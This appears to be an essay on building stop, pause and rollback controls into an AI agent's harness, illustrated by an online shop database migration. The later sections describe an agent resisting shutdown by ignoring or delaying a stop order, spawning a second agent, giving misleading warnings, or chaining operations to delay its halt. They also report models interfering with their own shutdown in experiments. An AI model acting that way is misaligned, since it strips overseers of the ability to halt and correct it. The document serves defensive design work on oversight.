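If an agent tries to quit but the owner still wants the operation finished, there is no reason to undo good work. The harness should send the agent back to finish or have another process complete the operation. If the owner cancels or hesitates, the right response depends on which step the operation has reached.

| Last completed step | Owner still wants the move | Owner cancels | Owner is unsure | Who decides after a change of mind |
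|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new orders | Forward | Back | Reopen, then hold | The owner |
| 2. Copy 10,000 orders | Forward | Back | Reopen on the old database, then hold | The owner |
| 3. Charge 50 dollars | Forward | Back | Reopen on the old database, then hold | The owner; the moving company decides on any cancellation fee |
| 4. Point the shop to the new database | Forward | Back | Point back, reopen, then hold | The owner, for the last time |
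| 5. Delete the old copy | Forward | Forward | Forward | The harness, by a rule the owner accepted at the start |
| 6. Reopen the shop | Forward | Hold | Hold | The owner, who can order a second move |
| 7. Email the owner | Done | Done | Done | The owner, who can order a second move |

Pausing is harmless only if the system is in a safe state. If the owner needs a day to think after step 2, the harness should reopen the shop on the old database before it waits. The copy will be out of date by the time the owner answers, but refreshing it is better than losing a day of orders.

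The agent shouldn't make any of these decisions, because it might misread an offhand remark from the owner as a cancellation. It can point out that the old database is about to disappear, but the harness should ask the owner to confirm before it undoes anything, and keep the shop in a safe state while it waits.

Some changes don't require a choice between finishing the operation and undoing it. If the owner writes after step 3 that the old database should stay, the harness can drop step 5 and continue. If the owner wants a different database company, the harness should undo the first move before starting the second, because changing the destination halfway would leave some orders with each company.

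### Three kinds of halt and how long they take

A Stop hook doesn't block a user's interrupt, and it shouldn't, but a person who interrupts after step 5 leaves the shop closed. A harness could offer three kinds of halt:

- An immediate halt sends nothing further.
- A halt at the next safe stopping point continues the plan until the operation can wait.
- A halt after rollback undoes the completed steps first.

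The longest waits follow from the times above, if ordinary code carries out the remaining steps.

| Kind of halt | Longest wait | When the longest wait occurs | What the owner is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Under a second, if the harness checks for a stop order before every call | At any step | Whatever the last step left, perhaps with an unknown outcome |
| At the next safe stopping point | 11 min 50 s | The order comes as the shop is closing | A working shop on the new database |
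| After rollback | 2 min 30 s | The order comes as the charge goes out | A working shop on the old database and a refund |

Rollback takes longest when it starts while a charge is still being processed. The harness may need 60 seconds to learn whether the charge went through and 90 more to undo everything. If the order to stop comes after the deletion has begun, the harness can no longer roll back, and going forward to a working shop takes up to 30 seconds.

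Halting at the next safe stopping point works badly with this plan. If the owner changed their mind as the shop closed, the agent would take almost 12 minutes to stop, and by then it would have completed the whole move, including the deletion. In the staged migration, which keeps the shop open, the longest wait would be about a minute, because the agent can stop after any batch of orders or once the outcome of the charge is known.

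These limits assume that every service responds. If the payment service is down for three hours, a halt after rollback could also take three hours. The harness should let the owner switch to an immediate halt at any time, and show them what that halt will leave behind.

Some existing software already offers graded halts. UK AISI's *Control Channel*, from the manual for the British AI Security Institute's model-testing software, describes four:

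| Command | What happens to work already running | Can it resume? |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | It finishes, and nothing new starts | No |
| Pause | It finishes, and nothing new starts | Yes |
| Hard pause | Each run stops before its next model call | Yes |
| Cancel | The software interrupts it | Only by running it again |

After an ordinary pause, the wait lasts until the longest piece of work in progress finishes. A cancel can replace a drain that takes too long, because a stronger request overrides a weaker one. The shop's harness could use the same rule.

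None of the four commands accounts for safe stopping points. A hard pause could hold the shop's agent between steps 5 and 6, leaving the shop closed. A run's overall time limit also keeps counting during a hard pause, so a long one could use up the time the harness had reserved for reaching a safe stopping point.

UK AISI warns that cancelling a tool call is "not a guarantee the tool stops", because some code may never respond to the signal. The call then stays pending, and the operator has to cancel the whole run or kill the process. If the cancellation works, the model gets an ordinary timeout message, which doesn't show whether a charge had already gone through.

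### How machines stop

Engineers who build industrial machines have the same problem, because a crane that loses power mid-lift could drop its load. The EU's machinery rules, published on EUR-Lex, require that loads not fall freely and unexpectedly, even if the power fails or the operator stops working the machine. They also require that if the power supply to a vehicle's power-assisted steering fails, the driver can still steer for as long as it takes to stop.

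A database transaction gives similar protection, since the server undoes the changes when the agent disappears. A saga gives less protection because a program has to keep running to undo the steps.

Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* lists three categories of stop from an American standard for industrial machinery. The last column applies them to the shop.

| Category | What the machine does | Equivalent for the shop's agent |
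|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | Lose access to the model and tools at once |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | Lose access after ordinary code has undone the move |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | Keep access after ordinary code has undone the move |

An emergency stop should protect machinery and work in progress as well as the operator, according to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*. *Stop Categories*, a reposted guide to machine safety, reports that three major standards allow only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, although a Canadian standard also permits category 2. If the same principle applied to agents, an emergency halt would always end with the agent losing its passwords and permissions. Otherwise, a confused or hijacked agent could restart the move as soon as the rollback finished.

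European law has a similar requirement for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's provision on human oversight, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The article doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit. An agent that moves online shops probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but a designer could still adopt the rule.

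### What OpenAI can stop in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

1. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job.
2. When the job next requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
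3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay.

Halting the model quickly stops it from deciding anything further, which matters most if the model is dangerous. But it doesn't make outside systems safe. A charge that is already processing can still go through, and a script that the agent started earlier may keep running. The steps that the agent has completed also remain in effect, so a shop that it closed before the halt stays closed.

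The delay could matter too. If a similar system controlled the shop's agent, the owner might order a stop just after step 3. In the next 30 seconds, the agent could point the shop to the new database and delete the old one. The harness could catch the order in time with a second check just before the deletion.

Control Room also blocks output if it fails, so that nobody can escape control by breaking it. One fault could therefore halt every connected job at once, whatever step each had reached. That is probably a good tradeoff in research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that research models work in sandboxes, where an abrupt halt should seldom disrupt a real business. A company running thousands of live migrations would need another way to finish or undo them.

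### A duty to finish as a reason to resist

A designer could instead make the agent responsible by instructing it never to leave the shop closed. The agent would then have a reason to resist a stop order after step 5, because obeying would break its instructions. It might ignore the order, delay its answer or start a second agent to finish the work.

Arbital's *Shutdown problem* argues that this difficulty arises with almost any goal. Even an agent whose only goal is to bring someone coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't bring the coffee if it is off. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in staged experiments.

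A fixed goal also causes trouble when people change their minds. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI that has to make as many paperclips as possible. If its owner later wants staples, the AI won't cooperate, because reprogramming it would lead to fewer paperclips. The essay's alternative is to make the AI uncertain about its goal. If an agent treated "move the shop" as its best guess at what the owner wants, it would have to count a stop order as evidence that the guess was wrong.

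*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. The second half is especially relevant to lock-ins. After step 5, the agent can truthfully warn that stopping will keep the shop closed. But an agent that wanted to continue could give the same warning after step 2, when undoing the move would take 30 seconds. An owner under pressure might not be able to tell whether the warning is true, so it should come from the harness's record rather than from the agent.

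A lock-in could also let the agent delay its shutdown. If the harness always waits for open operations to end, the agent can keep starting a new operation before it closes the previous one. The harness can prevent this by rejecting new operations once a stop order arrives and by setting the deadline for each operation before it begins.

In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) distinguishes stopping an AI from stopping what it has set in motion. In his example, an AI builds self-replicating nanomachines to paint a car pink. A shutdown button would switch off the AI but might leave the nanomachines running. An abort button would work only if the AI had designed the nanomachines from the start to destroy themselves on command, with as little further action from the AI as possible. Together, the half-completed plan and the abort should have very little effect on the world.

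The shop's move is abortable in this sense until step 5, if somebody has prepared the compensating actions. After the deletion, the safest course is to reopen the shop on the new database, which is a much larger change than returning to the old one. A plan can therefore have a safe end at every point without always being abortable.

### Leaving the last steps to a simpler program

Engineers usually give this duty to a separate program, which keeps a list of the steps that remain and the steps that would undo the work so far. After the agent is off, the program finishes the work or undoes it. The owner can then stop the agent at once without leaving the shop closed, and the agent can't truthfully claim that the shop depends on it.

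This works if the program can do the job without a model. The table shows how it would do in five situations.

| When the agent goes off | Can the program reach a safe end? |
|---|---|
| The shop is closed, and the old database is intact | Yes, by undoing the move |
| The old database is gone, and the shop is closed | Yes, if its own login can reopen the shop |
| The charge is in flight | Yes, if the payment service honours idempotency keys |
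| The agent has also copied the product photos, which nobody planned for | Partly: it can reopen the shop but doesn't know about the photos |
| The agent is negotiating a lower price with the database company | No, a person has to take over the conversation |

In the last two cases, it is safer to stop, let the program secure what it can, and leave the rest to a person than to have a second model clean up. The person who gave the stop order may not trust any model at that moment, and a model that keeps acting after the order is close to what the order was meant to prevent. Robust Agent Compensation has this weakness when it uses a model to choose the compensating actions.

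The program could also do harm by finishing a bad plan. Suppose an attacker has tricked the agent into naming the attacker's server as the new database, and the owner notices and orders a stop after step 2. If the program's default is to finish, it will point the shop to the attacker's server and delete the only safe copy. If it is stopped before the pivot, it should therefore undo its completed steps by default. It should also accept only actions and inputs that somebody approved before the move began, so that the agent can't add a refund to a stranger's card.

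After the pivot, finishing the remaining steps is the right default for an ordinary stop, but not for an attack. If the orders are already on the attacker's server, keeping the shop closed may be the least harmful choice. A program can't tell these situations apart, so the owner must be able to stop it too. Norman kept an ordinary power switch beside the soft one for much the same reason. A simple program has no goals of its own that would lead it to resist being stopped.

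The agent might still have a reason to resist being stopped. If its goal is to complete the move, a program that safely undoes the move still defeats that goal. Using a separate program removes the argument that shutdown would harm the owner, but it doesn't solve the general problem Arbital describes. It can help a little to instruct the agent to work on the move until someone tells it to stop, rather than to make sure the move gets done. Whether a model reliably follows that distinction depends on its training. The owner's ability to stop the agent should depend on controls outside the model, such as the permission checks in Control Room and passwords the harness can withdraw.
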